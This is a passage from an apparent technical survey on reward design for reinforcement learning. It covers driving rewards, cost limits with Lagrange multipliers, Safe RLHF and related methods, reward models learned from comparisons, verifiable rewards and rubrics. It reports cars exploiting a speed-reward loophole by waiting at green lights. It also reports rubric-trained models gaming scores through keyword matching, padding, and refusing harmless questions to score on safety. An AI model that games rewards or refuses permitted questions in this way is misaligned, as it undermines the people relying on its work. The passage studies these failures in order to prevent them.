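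The same paper's benchmark gives a run a score of zero if the car causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A parked car therefore scores the same as a crashed one, and a car that arrives once and crashes 999 times scores higher than one that never sets off. The score makes sense for comparing cars that all have to drive, but not for deciding whether a car should drive at all.

### Shaping, loopholes and missing outcomes

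To find unsafe shaping, the designer looks for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result, and checks whether a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping covers them. The surveyed papers rewarded staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined ten reward functions closely and found that eight used shaping. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

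To check for loopholes, the designer takes a run with some undesirable behavior, changes as little as possible to remove that behavior, and compares the two returns. If the original scores higher, the function probably encourages the fault. Jaeger and colleagues found such a loophole in the Roach reward, which gives points for driving at the right speed. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing there earned points with no risk of a crash, and some cars learned to stop at green lights and wait for the next red one. Working out the score for one wait at a green light by hand could have exposed this before training, but only if someone had thought to test that behavior.

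Deciding which outcomes a reward function is missing takes judgment. Knox and colleagues compared each function with a list of what matters in driving: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. A function with no term for passengers treats a smooth ride and a violent one as equally good. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner later found nine papers whose rewards left out comfort. They also criticized the usual fixed crash penalty because it treats a slow bump and hitting a pedestrian at high speed as equally bad.

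Redundant terms cause the opposite problem. If a function penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. Dropping either term would leave something out, because collisions also hurt people and repairs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, then removing the last part.

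Like Booth and colleagues, they accept trial and error in designing shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward. They also let a designer correct the true reward after a trained system's behavior reveals something new about what people want.

### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues object that the eight checks are hard to do by hand in a setting as complicated as driving. A person can easily compare three imagined trips, but can't go through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad behavior. They call for software to do the testing, and suggest starting with existing programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

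No such system covers all eight checks, but the comparison of preferences is easy to automate. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, the program ranks the same pairs by return, and, if there are no ties,

score = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs.

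A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Computing the score doesn't require a training run or a correct reward to compare against. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, as long as the runs being compared start the same way.

The pairs can include gambles, so the score can also cover risk. In one of the paper's examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time averages 4, so the function ranks it above the parked car. If a person disagrees with the function about that pair but agrees about the other five, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That looks fairly good, even though the one disagreement is about whether a 10 percent chance of a crash is acceptable. Every pair counts equally, so a designer should look at the disagreements as well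 as the total.

The score seems to help people choose and design reward functions. In an 11-person study using Hungry Thirsty, people picked the reward function that trained well 41 percent more often when they had the score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of landings and which landing an expert preferred, and six people also saw the score. Landers trained with those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five, though the groups were very small and the results within them varied widely. The people with the score also reported a 30 percent lower workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared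 with 50 times for those without it.

A test on fifteen pairs can't reveal a loophole that none of the pairs contains. It also can't reveal that a function counts the same damage twice if the function still ranks the pairs correctly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* describes a method meant to prevent this double counting at the design stage. The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome needs no term of its own if the function already covers all of its direct causes. For example, if repair costs depend only on collisions and wear, terms for collisions and wear are enough. An algorithm then finds the set of terms with the lowest total measurement cost that covers every outcome the designer listed. The method relies on the diagram being right, and it can't add an outcome that the designer forgot.

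## Limiting harm with a separate cost

When a designer subtracts a crash penalty from a driving reward, enough progress can always make up for a crash. A designer who doesn't want that trade can count the harm separately and keep the count under a limit. Engineers also call this count a cost, in a second sense of the word. The thermostat's cost was a reward with its sign changed, so a lower cost was always better. When a cost has a limit, the system gains nothing by reducing it further once it is under the limit, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit.

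### The constrained problem

In a constrained decision problem, the designer writes a reward, a cost and a limit d, and looks for the policy with

the highest expected total reward, provided that expected total cost ≤ d.

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit. For example, the clinic's booking program could maximize the number of patients seen while keeping average overtime under 120 minutes a week and average cancellations under five.

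A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose behavior A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, behavior B has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and the limit on cost is 1. If the penalty is 0.5 times the cost, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 6, so the system always picks A, whose cost is four times the limit. If the penalty is 2 times the cost, A scores 2, so the system always picks B and uses none of the allowed cost. If the penalty equals the cost, both score 6, and every mixture of A and B ties, including mixtures that exceed the limit.

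The constrained problem has a better answer. If the system uses A with probability p, its expected cost is 4p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The limit requires p to be at most 1/4, so the best policy uses A a quarter of the time, with an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the same difficulty, in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy.

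A limit is also easier to choose than a weight. If the designer doubles both rewards, the best mixture with a limit is still one quarter A, but a penalty weight would have to double as well. A car's designer could take an acceptable crash rate from accident statistics and use it as the limit, without working out the matching penalty of 10 million points. The training program still has to measure the crash rate, and checking a limit of one crash in 100,000 trips takes several hundred thousand trips.

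### How the Lagrangian method sets the penalty

The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract a penalty after all, but to let the training program adjust its weight. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), and the system maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − d).

After each round of training, the program adds a small step size times (average cost − d) to λ, and keeps λ from falling below zero. λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The table shows the first seven rounds of the example, with λ starting at 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. It leaves out λ × d, which adds the same amount to both scores.

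| Round | λ | Score of A (10 − 4λ) | Score of B | Choice | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 6 | A | 4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | B | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | A | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6 | B | 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6 | B | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | B | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | A | 4 | 1.5 |

From round 3 on, the system uses A once every four rounds, as it should. With smaller steps, λ would stay closer to 1, its correct value here. That value is the extra reward the system could earn per unit of additional permitted cost. Raising the limit from 1 to 2, for example, would let the system use A half the time and earn 8 instead of 7.

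But no single round's policy produces the right mixture. A system that keeps the policy from round 6 always uses B, and one that keeps the policy from round 7 always uses A. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making λ part of the state and continuing to update it while the system is in use, so the system keeps switching between behaviors in the right proportion.

The method also works only if some policy can meet the limit. If the limit were below 2 and every behavior had a cost of at least 2, λ would rise forever. The theorem that Liu and colleagues use requires a policy that keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

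### What an average limit permits

The best policy in the example has an average cost of 1, but three quarters of its uses have a cost of 0 and one quarter have a cost of 4. If each use is for a different patient, one patient in four bears four times the limit. A limit of 1 on every case would rule out A and leave a reward of 6. The average limit raises the reward to 7, but only by allowing harm in some cases.

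Costs below zero make the problem worse. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though half its answers are unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

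### Safe RLHF

Language models became a major use of this method with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a score learned from people's judgments of its answers. A single score has to cover both being helpful and avoiding harm, which often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete answer is more helpful in the narrow sense, but a refusal is safer.

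Dai and colleagues therefore collected the judgments separately. Crowdworkers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall ranking.

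The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every answer to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost and used the Lagrangian method to enforce it. (*Safe RLHF-V*, a 2025 version for models that also take images, gives the details of such an update. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) estimates the cost with a moving average and adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.)

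Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, each with new answers, labels, and reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, these leads correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons.

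Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. The researchers tested a model that is weak by current standards, used single-turn conversations, and wrote some of the evaluation prompts themselves.

### Penalizing each unsafe answer

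Peng and colleagues later measured how often models gave unsafe answers even when their average cost was within the limit. They scored a released Safe RLHF model with a cost model from the same project. Its average cost was −12.5, far below the limit of 0, but 9 percent of its answers were unsafe. When they applied Safe RLHF to a newer model, Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.9 and 23 percent of answers were unsafe.

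Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one. The penalty weight can only rise, up to a cap. By the cost model's scores, RePO raised the share of safe answers from 90.58 to 96.08 percent for Alpaca-7B and from 76.74 to 91.46 percent for Llama3.2-3B. Its answers also scored higher for helpfulness than Safe RLHF's. RePO pushes toward keeping every answer within the limit, but some answers were still unsafe.

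A count of unsafe answers still treats mild and severe harm alike. Suppose one model has a cost of 1 on every answer, and another has a cost of 100 on one answer in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. If we average only the worst 5 percent of answers, the first model's average is still 1, but the second's is 20. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison in training. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers, compares them with the sorted costs of the original model's answers, and can give the highest costs more weight.

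The version of RAD that counts only the worst answers produced 97 percent safe answers, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, but was less helpful. A version that weighted all answers equally reached 92 percent, so the gain seems to depend on the weighting. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the worst-case version won 29 percent of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, Safe RLHF won 25 percent, and the rest were ties. This four-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

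### When the cost model marks safe answers as unsafe

Every method so far depends on the cost model's scores. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that ranking pairs of answers distorts these scores. Even when both answers are safe, the crowdworker must say which is more harmful, and training then raises that answer's cost to separate it from the other. The answer's safety label pulls its cost back toward the safe range below zero, but five answers produce ten comparisons and only five labels. In a small calculation with twice as many comparisons as labels, Pandit and colleagues fix the safer answer's cost at −0.9 and find that the other safe answer's cost rises to about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

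The calculation is weaker than it looks. In Dai and colleagues' formula, every comparison includes safety labels for both answers, so adding comparisons also adds labels. With equal numbers, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is safe. Real training could also separate the two answers by lowering the safer answer's cost, without making either one look unsafe.

There is much stronger evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model rejects too many safe answers. In one test on 1,000 answers, it accepted only 230, although a human expert had confirmed at least 842 as safe. It gave an unsafe score to a refusal that read "social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it". Pandit and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. This sensitivity may matter more than the pairs.

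Their method, CS-RLHF, trains the cost model on 2,500 answers labeled simply safe or unsafe. It also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0).

In the example with A and B, maximizing this formula gives the right mixture for any λ above 1. With λ at 2, using A a quarter of the time scores 7, always using B scores 6, and always using A scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a reward of at least zero; without that assumption, λ must be twice as large. If the largest reward is 10 and ε is 0.1, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 100. In practice they used a moderate value, because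 a λ of 30 already made the answers much less helpful.

On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, these ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model, and the margin was narrower when people compared 1,172 pairs of answers. They found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful in 677 pairs and Safe RLHF's in 455.

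As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, the training formula limits only average harm, despite the word "certifiable". Their limit on individual answers applies later, when the model is in use. The system writes several answers, subtracts a penalty from the score of each one that is over the limit, and shows the answer with the highest score. If at least one answer is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε.

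### Testing the limit before release

A model can meet an average limit on its training prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the others under a stricter limit than the real one. It then runs a safety test on the prompts it set aside, calculating

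upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √number of answers),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence required. If the upper bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is 0 and a model's answers have an average cost of −0.5, with a standard deviation of 4. At 90 percent confidence, 400 answers give an upper bound of about −0.24, so the model passes. With 25 answers, the upper bound is about 0.55 and the same model fails, because so few answers could easily give a misleading average.

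HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model over the limit is at most 10 percent, or another level the designer chooses. In 30 trials at the 10 percent level, it never returned such a model. In another test, with five limits and one trial each, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and people trying to get around the limit will deliberately write prompts that don't. The limit of 0 is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues trained this cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels. As with other scores learned this way, a cost of 0 doesn't necessarily mark the border between safe and unsafe answers. Even if the test shows that the average cost is below 0, someone still has to find out how safe an answer with a cost of 0 is.

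### Applying the limit when the model is used

Retraining a model every time the limit changes takes a lot of computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LARA, that leaves the model unchanged and applies the limit as it answers. The model writes several answers, and LARA picks the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. Before release, a program finds λ using a small set of prompts. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so the program can repeatedly halve the range of possible λ values until the average meets the limit.

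A fixed λ can single out the right mixture of A and B here because the method's theory includes a penalty for departing from the original model. Without that penalty, no fixed weight could do so. Suppose the original model uses A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1. By the method's formula, the best policy then uses A and B in the ratio e^(4 − 4λ) to 1. At λ = 1 it uses A half the time, and at λ ≈ 1.27 it uses A a quarter of the time, which is the constrained optimum. This suggests that a better-chosen fixed weight might have come closer to Safe RLHF than the seven that Dai and colleagues tried.

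For the Llama model, the program chose a λ of 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA did better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2 made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues explain that this judge tends to give an answer similar ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. That is plausible, but the judge may also miss the harm that the cost model measures.

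### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it limits | What its theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average cost | nothing about the model that training produces |
| RePO | cost above the limit, answer by answer | no unsafe answers if training finds the exact solution |
| RAD | the spread of costs, relative to the original model | lower risk than the original model, if no part of the spread gets worse |
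| CS-RLHF, in training | average cost | an excess of at most ε, if λ is large enough and training finds the best policy |
| CS-RLHF, in use | each answer shown | an excess of at most ε, if λ is large enough and one of the answers is within the limit |
| HC-RLHF | average cost | a small, chosen probability of returning a model over the limit, if prompts stay similar |
| LARA | average cost | a λ close to the right value, given enough prompts and sampled answers |

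LARA's λ has this meaning only when the system chooses among complete answers. If the system uses λ to steer each word as the model writes, the value is a reasonable guess with no guarantee.

All these guarantees concern the cost model's scores, which can be wrong about harm. Dai and colleagues' final cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels about 86 percent of the time. With RePO, 96 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers were safe by the cost model's scores, but only 72 percent were safe according to GPT-4, on a largely different set of prompts. A limit on each answer is especially vulnerable to such errors, because a harmful answer passes if its cost is scored too low. When the limit applies to an average, a score that is too high can offset one that is too low.

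## Getting the number from human judgments, programs and rubrics

The clinic could write a formula for its booking program because days of waiting and minutes of overtime are easy to count, but nobody has a formula for how considerate a reply to a worried patient is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward for such goals from people's feedback and then training a system to maximize it. The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, as a diner can tell good soup from bad without being able to cook.

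Human judgments suit goals like tone or taste, where people recognize quality but can't define it. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, a program can supply the reward more cheaply than human raters. Rubrics suit tasks where no program can check the answer but an expert can list what it should contain. A rubric is a written set of criteria, which a language model usually applies to each answer.

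### Inferring a reward from behavior

One way to learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward function that would explain someone's recorded behavior. If a driver regularly spends ten extra minutes to avoid a $3 toll, the program can infer that ten minutes are worth less than $3 to that driver. The inferred reward is often more useful than a copy of the behavior. When the usual road closes, a system can use the reward to plan a new route that fits the driver's priorities, which it couldn't do with only a record of the driver's turns.

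The first methods, from the early 2000s, looked for the reward under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people choose with some random error, picking better options more often than worse ones. But people also make systematic mistakes; the driver, for example, may have forgotten that the toll road exists.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions. Suppose Ana eats cake every evening. At least three pairs fit:

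| Ana's reward | Ana's planner | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| cake is good | picks the action with the highest reward | eats cake |
| cake is bad | picks the action with the lowest reward | eats cake |
| nothing matters | eats cake whatever the reward is | eats cake |

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help. The proof assumes that the program already has a complete description of what she would do in every situation, and all three pairs still fit.

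Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second pair is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The third needs little more than a description of Ana's behavior, which any explanation must be able to generate. A realistic account, in which Ana likes cake, wants to be healthy and has less self-control at night, is longer than that. (The result holds for programming languages that can express operations like a minus sign briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.)

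Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful despite this result, but the designer has to supply an assumption about how people plan. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. For example, few of Ana's friends would conclude from her eating cake that she hates it and plans badly.

Asking people directly which of two answers they prefer still requires an assumption, because a choice, like other behavior, is indirect evidence of what they value. The standard formula for learning from choices assumes that people usually pick the option they value more.

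### From comparisons to scores

Learning a reward from human comparisons, the method later used to train chatbots, was first tried at scale on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, and they typically took three to five seconds to answer. One network learned a reward from the answers while another learned to maximize the current version of that reward, and the second network's behavior provided new clips to compare.

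People judged less than 1 percent of the system's experience. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is unclear how to write a reward for that task by hand. Continuing to ask people for comparisons during training also kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The reward came from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

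probability that a person prefers A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50 percent. A score gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from observed preferences. If people prefer A 70 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to another therefore never exceeds 95 percent, however large the difference in reward.

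The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73 percent chance that the first answer is preferred as scores of −100 and −101, so zero has no fixed meaning. People also usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. A poem that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1 on another.

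To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a language model and replace its next-word output with a single number. Training then reduces the loss

−ln(predicted probability of the choice that the person made).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Lambert describes how developers collect more comparisons per prompt by asking people to rank several answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap so much that the reward model could overfit to them, so OpenAI kept them together in one training step for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model.

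A choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one. For Llama 2, Meta also used the strength of each preference to set how far apart the two responses' scores should be. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Without strength ratings, the reward model can learn about strength only from how often people make the same choice.

### Training against the learned score

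Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the language model. The usual objective is to maximize

average score − β × drift from the starting model.

Drift, also called the KL divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the starting probabilities. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

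Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, one with a score of 1 and the other with a score of 0. With β at 1, the objective looks like this:

| Share of the better answer | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The best policy gives the better answer 73 percent of the time, the same rate at which people prefer it. A smaller β allows more drift. The share rises to 88 percent when β is 0.5 and to practically 100 percent when β is 0.05. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away from them.

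RLHF is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's account, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then use preferences to adjust its style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and then train it on tasks that a program can check. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Language models also make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Yang and colleagues describe a system in which an earlier version of the model being trained chose the preferred answers.

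### One score for people who disagree

A 70 percent preference can mean that everyone leans slightly toward the same answer, or that seven people in ten are certain of one answer and the other three are certain of the other. The formula gives a gap of 0.85 in both cases. Leike and colleagues left the question of whose preferences should count outside the scope of their proposal, but the standard training method builds in an answer by treating the two cases the same.

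In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who the person is, what they were told to judge, and the day of the week. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. The low-income students among them need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, while the others would prefer different information.

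Suppose 80 percent of the customers have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each of them and +20 to each of the others. The average value of mentioning it is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer without it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. RLHF then trains the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant.

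The answer most people prefer doesn't always get the highest score. Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that, when people compare random pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. If 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, then B scores highest even though most people prefer A, because B beats the other answers 70 percent of the time on average and A beats them 60 percent of the time.

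| Answer | Against the first rival | Against the second rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B | 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A | 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A | 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A. The majority can make A win by falsely claiming to rank the answers A, C, B, which lowers B's count to 40 percent and raises C's to 50 percent. People who know how a company uses their ratings therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

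Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use comparisons alone to recover the average value people assign to an option, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings would make this possible, but a small group with extreme ratings could then outweigh everyone else.

Distributional preference learning is one way to make the disagreement visible. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where people's choices conflict, and a cautious developer can use a low score from the range as the reward.

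They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. The reward model scored one safe answer and one harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
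| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since the distributional model's average score alone did worse than the standard model. Another version of the model also detected the mixture. The observed text explained 89 percent of the variation in its scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on both together. These tests cover only the reward model, so they don't show how often a chatbot trained with it would give harmful answers. Caution also wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students, because the comparisons still don't show how much more the grant matters to them.

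When the developer knows that two objectives conflict, it can collect separate judgments for each, as Safe RLHF did with its cost model. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes letting people answer "incomparable" and training the reward model on that answer too. Christiano and colleagues had discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. But a person may reasonably be unable to choose between a faster drive and a safer one, and the developer can learn from that answer where the objectives conflict.

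The formula gives each option a score for each objective. A preference is likely when one option scores higher on every objective, and an answer of "incomparable" is likely when each option scores higher on some. With one plausible choice of settings, an option that leads by 2 on both speed and safety has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. If it leads by 2 on speed but trails by 2 on safety, the chance of an "incomparable" answer is 82 percent.

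The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no suitable formula gives a convex loss, one with the bowl shape that lets training reliably find the best fit. The developer must also decide how many objectives there are, and the result is a set of trade-offs rather than one best policy.

### Programs that check the answer

A program is better suited than human opinion to checking answers such as 17 × 23 = 391. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, which feed the code sample inputs and check its outputs. Simple pattern matching can check whether an answer follows a required format.

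DeepSeek's R1 made this approach central to training reasoning models in 2025 by showing how much it could improve a model's mathematical reasoning. Checking an answer takes very little computation, so a developer can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to compare them. The check also stays equally accurate throughout training, while a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the answers change. The developer needs only the final answers, because the model generates its own reasoning.

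This reward is sparse, so a model must succeed at least occasionally to learn from it. If a model never succeeds, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends training it on worked solutions first.

"Verifiable" describes only the part of the goal that the program checks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) lists common gaps. Mathematics rewards usually ignore the steps, so a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets full marks for answering 1/4. A program may also reject a correct answer, such as 0.25 when the stored answer is 1/4. Unit tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and they don't measure whether the code is readable unless somebody writes a separate check.

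Process reward models fill the first gap by scoring each step of a solution. In the best-known early version, people labeled the steps by hand. To save money, later researchers had a model finish the solution many times from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. With either kind of label, the developer again relies on a learned model that can be wrong.

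Giving partial credit seems like another easy improvement, but it can slow learning. In a simplified setting, Shang and colleagues show that training raises the weight of an answer at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a half-right answer 39 percent and a fully right answer 1 percent, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.205. The probability of a half-right answer grows at a rate of 0.39 × (0.5 − 0.205) = 0.115, and that of a right answer at 0.01 × (1 − 0.205) = 0.008, about fourteen times slower. The model therefore moves toward half-right answers and can stay there for a very long time. If half-right answers get a reward of 0 instead, the average reward is 0.01 and only the probability of a right answer grows. So a reward that is less accurate about the quality of half-right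 answers can lead to better results. This applies when half-right answers are much more common than right ones at the start.

### Rubrics

Suppose the clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and a patient asks how to prepare for a blood test. A program can't easily judge the reply, but a nurse can write down what it should contain. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula:

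reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

where each s is a language model's score for one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The nurse writes three criteria, and the chatbot produces two replies. The first is "Don't eat for ten hours before the test. Water is fine." The second is "Fasting is important before some tests. Please follow the fasting instructions that apply to you, and ask us about your regular medicines."

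| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses fasting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions regular medicines | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Is easy to read | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The second reply gets a perfect score but doesn't tell the patient whether to eat breakfast. Shan and Shao call this kind of fault surface pattern matching, because the reply repeats the rubric's key words without doing what the criterion was for. They also describe verbosity exploitation, in which the model pads its answers to look complete, and criterion bleeding, in which it satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing harmless questions to score well on safety.

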